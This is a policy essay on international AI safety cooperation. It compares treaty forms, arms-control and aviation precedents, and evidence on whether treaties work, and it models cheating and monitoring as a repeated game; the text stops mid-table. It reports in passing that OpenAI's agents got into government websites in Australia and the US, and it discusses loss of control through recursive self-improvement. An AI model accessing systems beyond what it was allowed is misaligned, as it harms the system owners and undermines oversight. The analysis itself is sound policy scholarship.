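# International AI safety cooperation: what arms-control and aviation-safety agreements teach

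## Treaties, pledges and safety standards: the background

International AI safety cooperation is governments' effort to make artificial intelligence less dangerous through agreements with one another, in addition to their domestic laws. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few developers build with very large computing resources. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about virology, so it is hard to regulate one use without affecting the others.

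Because the most advanced AI models keep changing, lawmakers have looked for something they can measure. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is a rough guide. More compute has tended to bring more capability, but that is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

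Nearly all frontier AI developers are companies in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best known in China. Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, so they could promise to stop building them, but a government that makes a promise about frontier AI must then get private firms to comply.

### Dangers that cross borders

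A state might want foreign governments to make promises about AI safety partly because harm from AI does not stay in the developer's country. Scholefield and colleagues add two reasons from the literature. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking who is doing what requires help from other countries, and competing states may neglect safety unless they agree not to.

Accidents are the easiest case to picture. An AI agent is software, built on a model, that carries out long tasks online with little human supervision. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* describes how OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites in 2026, so a failure at an American company also affected Australia. The most extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. Experts disagree about how likely that is and how soon it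 could happen. Much of the current worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

Misuse is different because the user intends harm and the system does what the user wants. The standard examples are cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though the authorities had not yet identified who was behind it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That comparison depends heavily on how investigators decide whether AI assisted an attack, and the increase may simply be the result of their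 looking harder.

Racing between developers is also a risk, though an indirect one. It makes accidents and misuse more likely because a developer that stops to test loses ground to one that does not. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 and said afterwards that the pause had hurt it competitively. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company now wants common industry standards, so that firms are not disadvantaged by taking longer over testing and security. A leading company has other reasons to like rules that bind its competitors, but the complaint is plausible, and it applies to governments too. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in November of a race to the bottom on safety standards.

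### What an agreement can look like

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Agreements called conventions, protocols or pacts are also treaties if the parties meant to bind themselves. A bilateral treaty has two parties and a multilateral treaty has more. International law has no police force, so "binding" mostly means that a breach gives the other parties lawful grounds to respond, for instance by suspending their own obligations, and that a state normally has to follow the treaty's withdrawal clause if it wants to leave. This clause sets out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give.

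A framework convention is deliberately vague at first. The parties agree on broad aims and a procedure, then fill in the specific duties later through protocols. The UN climate convention works this way, as does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Although the AI convention is legally binding, it does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence.

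A political commitment is a public promise by governments that is not legally binding. Leaders can make one quickly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, that is a political commitment, though for now outsiders know of it only from one side's description. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear missiles on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

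Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps, such as notifying a rival before a missile test or keeping a hotline open, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. One example is the channel the United States and China agreed on in September for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel and reports Bessent's insistence that the two countries will keep competing.

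A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or document something. Engineers usually write it, often in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, and following it is voluntary until a law, contract or treaty requires it. A treaty that requires developers to "evaluate" dangerous models means little until a standard defines what counts as an evaluation. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to make such evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive.

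Researchers disagree about which form of agreement to pursue for AI. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that sets a compute threshold, requires audits above it, and gives a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Others they review, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, think geopolitical competition is too fierce and ratification too slow for such a treaty. They would build on non-binding declarations and shared norms, which might make a firmer agreement possible later. The choice depends largely on whether voluntary promises will hold when they become difficult to keep, since being able to make promises quickly is of little use if they don't hold.

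### From signature to entry into force

Ratification is slow because of its procedure. Negotiators first settle a text and governments sign it, but for most important treaties, signing does not yet oblige a state to carry out the terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory that still has to ratify must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state ratifies by formally declaring that it consents to be bound, normally after its parliament or an equivalent body has approved the treaty.

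Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the obligations apply only once the treaty enters into force, and the text sets the condition for that. A treaty between two parties usually enters into force when they exchange their documents of ratification. Treaties with many parties generally require a set number of ratifications. Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, in December 1944, and it entered into force in April 1947, thirty days after the twenty-sixth state had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead names 44 states that must all ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

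Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would face this choice. If any twenty or thirty ratifications were enough, the treaty could enter into force without the United States and China and cover hardly any of the models that worry people. If it required both of those states to ratify, either could delay it indefinitely.

The United States has its own, unusually high bar for ratification. The president submits a signed treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee examines it first. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent, after which the president may ratify the treaty but does not have to. With all 100 senators present, 67 must vote yes and 34 can block. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so in practice a treaty needs support from both parties. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

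US presidents can bypass the treaty process by concluding an executive agreement, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Such an agreement binds the country internationally just as a treaty does. Both houses approved Richard Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles in this way. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification, and there is no realistic prospect of it publicly defeating the leadership. Chinese negotiators therefore have to worry about whether the Senate will approve a treaty the United States has signed, while American negotiators have no comparable worry about China's legislature.

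### Restraining rivals, coordinating partners

Arms control agreements, which restrain rivals who fear each other, are the first precedent people turn to when they discuss AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to have fewer missiles, and at times each preferred a ceiling on both arsenals to an open-ended build-up. But each also had reason to suspect that the other would secretly break an agreement, since a hidden advantage could be very useful. Arms controllers therefore emphasize verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are complying. Some of that evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites and seismic sensors, and some from on-site inspection, where foreign or international inspectors visit the places an agreement covers. Arms control is now in decline. New START, the last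 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House doubts that a model designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

States share an interest in aviation safety because they all lose when aircraft crash. An airliner takes off under one country's rules and lands under another's, carrying citizens of a dozen more, so every state depends on mechanics, pilots and controllers it does not employ. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the Chicago Convention, sets the standards. Under mutual recognition, states accept one another's certificates for aircraft and crews that meet those standards. A government might skimp on inspectors to save money, or lack trained people, but worse maintenance gives it no edge over a rival. The usual remedy is therefore an audit and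 some help, whereas an arms controller would look for concealment.

The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Because it excludes military aircraft, states that were preparing to fight each other in the air could cooperate on the safety of passenger flights.

Frontier AI resembles aviation for some risks and arms control for others. Accidents look like the aviation case, at least at first sight, because no government benefits when an AI agent gets into systems it was not meant to access. Racing resembles arms control because whoever slows down alone falls behind. Misuse has features of both. The American and Chinese governments both fear that AI will help criminals or terrorists with a biological weapon. But states carry out cyberattacks themselves, and Bessent describes the American lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in such attacks.

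Cooperation is also harder because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and dangerous ones. An AI agreement has no obvious way to leave out military systems as aviation agreements leave out military aircraft, because a model that finds a flaw so that a bank can repair it can also find the flaw for an intruder. A rival might learn what a system can do even from a plain accident report.

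Perry World House thinks that people overstate some of the obstacles specific to AI agreements. It argues that armies adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. It also argues that because the technology is commercial in origin, many testing practices are already partly public and easy to cite in an agreement. This seems right for AI in military command systems, but it is less reassuring about dangers that arise inside a developer's own training runs, before any army has adopted the technology.

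### Why December 2026

International cooperation on AI safety has become pressing because the people closest to the technology say that control is lagging behind. In a letter that Burnham made public on 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also said it was highly uncertain. On the same day, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, had already argued in September that warnings from the industry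 demand urgent international legal efforts.

Governments are far from agreeing on a response. Guterres has asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). At a gathering in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

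The leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, meet in Miami in mid-December, and Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology from bad actors. A G20 text like this would ordinarily be a political commitment and so would not need a Senate vote. But Burnham hopes to secure it at the leaders' summit in November 2027, and he has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act. For comparison, the Chicago Convention took two years and four months from signature to entry into force.

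## What past agreements can and cannot show about AI

Governments have been signing arms-control agreements for two centuries, and researchers have begun to count and compare them to find what might work for AI. These comparisons show fairly well what the agreements contain, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an agreement changed anyone's behaviour, which the drafters of an AI treaty would most like to know.

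### What 128 agreements contain

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 of these agreements, dated from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. The highest level is "verified compliance", where an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say they are doing. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Under "demonstrated compliance", states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Under "consultation", states can raise concerns with one another but have no binding way to settle them. The lowest level has no oversight and contains nearly 40% of the agreements, more than any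 other level.

States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February.

These results come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with the centre's data. Two days is a short time to classify legal texts, and the write-up is imprecise in places. One heading gives the 40% as a share of "all regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, and several agreements can cover the same weapon. The top category is also unclear. Its definition requires an independent body, yet Wan and colleagues illustrate it with the SALT and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's compliance. Someone who applied the definition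 strictly might well get a number other than 17.

Even if every agreement in the database were coded correctly, the data would not show that agreements without oversight fail. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, the year the database begins, limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes. It did not provide for inspectors, yet it is still in force, perhaps because a warship on a lake is hard to hide.

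The zero for the 2000s also has more than one possible explanation. Wan and colleagues think the political opportunity for agreements had passed, and they point out that major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. That is plausible, but negotiators in the 1990s had also dealt with much of what there was to verify, including chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and a global ban on chemical weapons only has to be negotiated once. A decade without new treaties can still include many inspections under existing ones.

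Wan and colleagues are not quite consistent about what made verified agreements possible. They write in one passage that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". In another, they write that the durable regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it, which sounds more like distrust. A tally by decade can't show which explanation is right.

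### Whether treaties change what states do

Finding out whether treaties work requires measuring their outcomes. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a research group at York University in Toronto, spent ten years collecting studies that did this, and published their synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

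The studies measured very different things, from child labour to migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty cut child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1, its Z is 4. If another finds a cut of 10 points, with a standard error of 8, its Z is only 1.25, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a single result statistically significant. The second treaty may have done more good, but the evidence for it is weaker. When the team reports no measurable effect, they mean that the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

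Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, while treaties in the other five fields studied (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security) did not measurably do so. Some were associated with worse outcomes. Child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. One of the largest reductions in child labour was associated with a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

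The team then compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of participants. Effects were largest in studies that measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself, which brings press attention and contact between officials, may matter more than the legal obligation. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already started to change.

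Poirier and Hoffman advise against new treaties that lack enforcement, except in trade and finance. Their review covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it does not test SALT, START or the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), the precedents people most often cite for an AI deal between Washington and Beijing. All three began as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Civil aviation is not one of the review's six fields. Poirier and Hoffman also say that many treaties in the five disappointing fields have either not worked or have had too little rigorous study, so the review does not show that all of these treaties failed.

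*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, and concluded that verification is essential. It contrasts the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention, and the programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

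The contrast is less clear than it looks, because by Wasil and colleagues' account an Iranian opposition group was the first to expose Iran's secret nuclear work publicly, in 2002. IAEA inspectors later found Iran in violation. The five cases therefore support inspection as a way to establish the facts once somebody is suspicious. They provide less evidence about whether inspection stops states from cheating. Five cases are also too few to overturn the larger review, but that review covers subjects from human rights to shipping, which makes it a poor guide to inspecting a weapons programme.

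### Promises that were easy to keep

States choose which treaties to join, which complicates both kinds of research. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the case made by pessimists about the NPT. They argue that states join because they have little or no intention of building the bomb, so the treaty screens states without constraining them.

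Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can make the treaty look more effective than it was. Suppose 90 of 100 states never wanted nuclear weapons and join the treaty, while the other ten stay out and five of them build a bomb. No member has nuclear weapons and half the non-members do, so the treaty looks like a success, even though every state did what it would have done without it. The NPT's real membership is close to this. Four UN members have never joined, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, though Israel does not admit it.

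A treaty may still change behaviour even if the governments that join it were already ready to comply. Political scientists debated this using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the rule tended to keep it, but Jana von Stein objected that they had accepted it once they were ready to comply. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins agreed that selection is a real problem. They replied that a treaty can both screen out governments unlikely to comply and constrain those that join, so proof of screening is not evidence against constraint. Their logic is right, but it leaves open how much of good behaviour is due to each effect.

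The IMF rule belongs to finance, one of the areas where Hoffman's team found consistent effects, so selection might also explain part of the success there and part of the finding on enforcement. A government that intends to comply has less to fear from a penalty clause, so treaties with penalties may do better partly because the states that accept them were going to comply anyway. Adding a penalty clause to an AI treaty would not change the intentions of a state that did not plan to comply, and might just keep it from signing.

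With nuclear weapons there are also very few cases. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that researchers can change their results by reinterpreting or adding a handful of historical events. The more fundamental problem is that even with accurate and plentiful records, it would be extremely hard to isolate what causes nuclear weapons to spread, because the ideal experiment would need a second version of the world to compare with ours. Hoffman and Poirier's own group, the Global Strategy Lab, has not found a way around this problem. When it announced new work on methods in June (Global Strategy Lab, 2026), lead author Tina Nanyangwe-Moyo listed the difficulty of measuring global impacts without counterfactuals among the field's challenges, along with inconsistent data across countries.

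### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Because the statistics support few firm conclusions, most people who write about AI treaties argue from particular precedents, usually nuclear ones. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that argue this way and collected the objections to doing so.

The most common objection is that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Hatz attributes this objection to Kaushik, to Klyman and Piliero, and to Sepasspour. A limit on warheads does not harm hospitals and banks, but a limit on AI models might harm them considerably. The objection seems decisive against copying a warhead limit directly, but weaker against copying other measures, such as a hotline.

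Stewart objects that AI is digital and hard to detect. The usual answer is to monitor the hardware. Baker argued in 2023 that if verifiers concentrate on chips, and governments prepare the methods and institutions in time, the task might become no larger than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing hardware, concede two limits. The first is that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. The second, which has no nuclear equivalent, is that a developer can release a trained model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), after which controlling the chips that trained it may help little.

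Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart all stress the role of private developers, whom a government must get to comply before it can keep a promise about AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the US government is reluctant to regulate these developers strictly because it wants the military advantages of leading in AI. The role of private developers is a fair objection to nuclear precedents, but a weaker one to arms control in general, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit privately owned chemical plants.

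Boudreaux and colleagues point to disagreement about the risk AI poses. After Hiroshima, nobody needed persuading that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. In contrast, McNamara cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, who argue that a malfunction in an AI system running national infrastructure would be serious but humanity would survive, and that talk of nuclear weapons distracts from such realistic dangers. Official opinion has moved since they wrote in 2023, as the UK AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026 shows, but even the institute called itself highly uncertain.

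Sepasspour adds that AI develops fast and unpredictably, so a rule may be out of date by the time states have ratified it. McNamara worries that leaders who describe AI as an arms race give each other reasons to hurry, and may end up with less safe systems as a result. He still wants to keep the comparison as a warning. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole and reserve it for military uses.

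Hatz replies that critics of the nuclear analogy assume people use it to find a template, when much of the literature uses it for other purposes. Some writers borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power is deterred from trying to dominate through AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it would need. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that a developer should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping its lead secret. The analogy also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy, even though the Baruch Plan for it failed. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to be much like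 a bomb. It is also useful to learn that a particular nuclear policy would not suit AI.

This argument is convincing for concepts, which anyone can borrow and adjust, but warnings require a closer match between AI and the precedent. Ord's warning applies only if rivals can steal or rediscover ideas about AI roughly as they did ideas about the bomb. That requires similarity in just one respect, far less than the critics demand, but somebody has to check it. The objection that AI is general-purpose matters a great deal to whether a government could accept giving up a whole class of systems, but not to whether spies can copy a file. The sensible test for any precedent is therefore to find the feature that made it work or fail, and ask whether AI shares it.

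The number of works Hatz included, 43, also doesn't measure support for the nuclear analogy. She left out publications that discuss it without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and those that make no recommendations for AI, so an author who briefly dismissed the comparison as useless was unlikely to be included. She cites such critics separately, and reports two cautions from within the literature. Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

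### The same test for aviation

Some of these objections don't apply to aviation. Private companies build airliners and private airlines fly many of them, so regulators have long experience making firms comply. Nobody disputes that crashes happen or that they are bad. Hatz describes researchers who draw lessons for domestic AI regulation from aviation and nuclear power as "quite optimistic".

Much of aviation safety's success depends on the kind of harm involved. A crash is visible, with wreckage, a passenger list and usually a flight recorder. Accidents are also frequent enough to learn from, because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and a fault that causes trouble once in a million flights will show up. Investigators can usually trace an accident to a part, a procedure or a decision, often soon enough to warn other airlines that fly the same type of aircraft.

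AI shares these features unevenly. Minor failures, such as the episodes in which OpenAI's agents got into government websites, are frequent, and people may well learn from them. But a victim may not notice when an intruder copies data, because the original stays in place. Identifying the attacker can also be slow. When Burnham told Parliament about the AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the authorities still did not know who was behind it.

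Even highly visible harm can be hard to attribute to an AI system. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Relying on a Military Times investigation, Wan and colleagues write that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, an AI platform the Pentagon uses for targeting. The data still classified the school as a military compound. One could blame the software, whoever should have updated the data, or the officers who relied on the result. International rules determine which state investigates an airliner crash and which others may take part, but no comparable rules cover missile strikes.

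Aviation regulators can also use the lessons of one accident to protect passengers on the same model for years, because an airliner type stays in service for decades. AI developers, however, may replace a model within months and cannot be sure that the next one will fail in the same way.

It is also hard to tell how much of aviation's safety record is due to international agreement. Flying became far safer after the Chicago Convention, but over the same decades engineers introduced jet engines, radar and better weather forecasting. Nearly every state belongs to ICAO, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with members. The common standards very probably helped, because particular repairs can be traced to particular investigations, which is better evidence than exists for most arms-control treaties. But that evidence comes from accidents that investigators could study afterwards. The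 worry about losing control of an AI system is that the first serious accident might leave nobody able to make repairs.

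## When rival states gain from restraint

A government loses nothing by promising not to build a weapon it never meant to build. A promise of restraint is harder when two governments would each like to cheat on it, but would both rather keep it than see it collapse. Game theorists model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous technology or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the race is expensive and neither gains on the other. If one races in secret while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each state gets more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they could have had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) follows Thomas Schelling in tracing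 arms control to the recognition that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can both gain from the same bargain.

Rival states can get out of this only because they usually face each other for years, so each can hold back for as long as the other does and start racing again if the other cheats. States behave roughly like this in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They think fear of such retaliation does far more to keep states in line than an agreement's legal force. But a state that breaks a promise in peacetime can hope that nobody notices, which is unlikely with a wartime violation such as a gas attack.

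### A small model of cheating and monitoring

The numbers in this example are invented and do not estimate any real race. The payoffs are the ones above, but the two states now play again every period. If one cheats, the other catches it with probability p and then abandons the deal for good, so both race from then on. Each state has a discount factor δ of 0.9, so it values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, and one two periods away at 0.81. Monitoring also exposes secrets, and closer monitoring exposes more, so it reduces each side's payoff by k × p every period.

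At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 today. Racing forever is therefore worth 10 and keeping the deal is worth 10 × (3 − kp), so the deal is worth 10 × (2 − kp) more than the race. A state that cheats once gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3), but with probability p it loses the deal from the next period on. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

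δ × p × (2 − kp) / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

With δ = 0.9, this becomes 9p(2 − kp) ≥ 2. If a state does not gain from cheating once, it does not gain from cheating repeatedly, because it faces the same calculation each time.

If monitoring exposes nothing (k = 0), the condition is 18p ≥ 2, so p must be at least 1/9. The deal can therefore hold even with quite poor monitoring, because a state that cheats has so much future cooperation to lose. At p = 1/9, a rival would take nine periods on average to catch a state that cheated continually.

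With k = 4, the condition becomes 18p² − 9p + 1 ≤ 0, or (6p − 1)(3p − 1) ≤ 0, which is true only for p between 1/6 and 1/3. Below 1/6, cheating is too likely to succeed. Above 1/3, the deal fails because exposure has reduced the deal's value so much that losing it is no longer much of a punishment. At p = 1/2, the deal is worth 1 per period, the same as racing.

For any k, the condition is 9kp² − 18p + 2 ≤ 0, which has a solution only if 18² ≥ 72k, meaning k is at most 4.5. When k is exactly 4.5, only p = 2/9 works. When k is higher, no level of monitoring works, and the two states race even though both would prefer a deal that each could trust.

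The discount factor δ matters just as much. With k = 0, the condition simplifies to p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, so the required p rises from 1/9 to 2/3 as δ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Below δ = 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. The states can also tolerate far less exposure, since at δ = 0.6 the deal fails once k exceeds 2/3.

A low δ can mean that leaders are impatient or that another round is less likely, because one side may win or a new technique may make the deal pointless. If δ is the chance of another round, the states expect about ten rounds in all when δ = 0.9 and two and a half when δ = 0.6. A state that cheats in a fast race therefore has less future cooperation to lose, so the monitoring has to be much better.

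A given monitoring system is also less effective against faster projects. Suppose a rival's intelligence service has a 10% chance each month of spotting a forbidden project. Its chance of catching the project before completion is 98% for a battleship that takes three years to build, but 27% for a three-month training run.

### Why monitoring can reveal too much

The cost k is a crude version of an idea from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). The paper starts from the puzzle that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, even though rivals could often reach the same political settlement without that expense. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

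Monitoring an arms agreement can itself be dangerous, because an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons can also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states won't reach a deal.

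In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one state may arm and the other monitors it, though they show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both may arm. The greater the temptation to cheat, the more monitoring a deal needs. That temptation depends on how quickly secret arming would succeed and how far it would shift the balance of power. If the monitoring state's own spies and satellites are enough, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the monitored state admits inspectors or hands over data, and exposure becomes a problem only in this case.

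In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing a rival could exploit, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would gain no more by cheating than by arming openly, and both sides would save the cost of the race. But in the small model above, even perfect monitoring can fail, because the cheater has a full period's advantage before anyone responds. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that periods are so short that little arming happens in any one of them. That assumption is reasonable for warships but doubtful for frontier AI if a single undeclared training run could produce a large lead.

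Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had them.

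Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see the ships being built. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The cases make it hard to deny that the trade-off exists, but it is less clear how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their claim that the Iraq War would have been avoided without the trade-off is also bold, given that Washington was already helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. And officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can always say that inspections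 would endanger national security. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

Frontier AI only partly meets this test. Very large data centres are easy to find, and private firms run most of those in the United States. That should help, since civilian sites usually hold fewer state secrets than army bases. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

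A government that took the threat of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" seriously would hesitate to tell its rival where its chips are and what each data centre is for, because the rival could use that information to choose targets.

Better technology does not automatically solve this. Daley argues that AI tools that could detect a forbidden training run could also work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking compliance records with data on power use, hiring and supply chains. In the small model, an improvement that raises p may also raise k. States would need methods that raise p without exposing secrets, like those Harack (2026) describes in *AI Verification*.

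### Telling a weapon from a product

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Daley borrows two concepts from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, monitors need to inspect more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, close inspection reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. In the small model, poor distinguishability lowers p for a given amount of access, and deep integration raises k.

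| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
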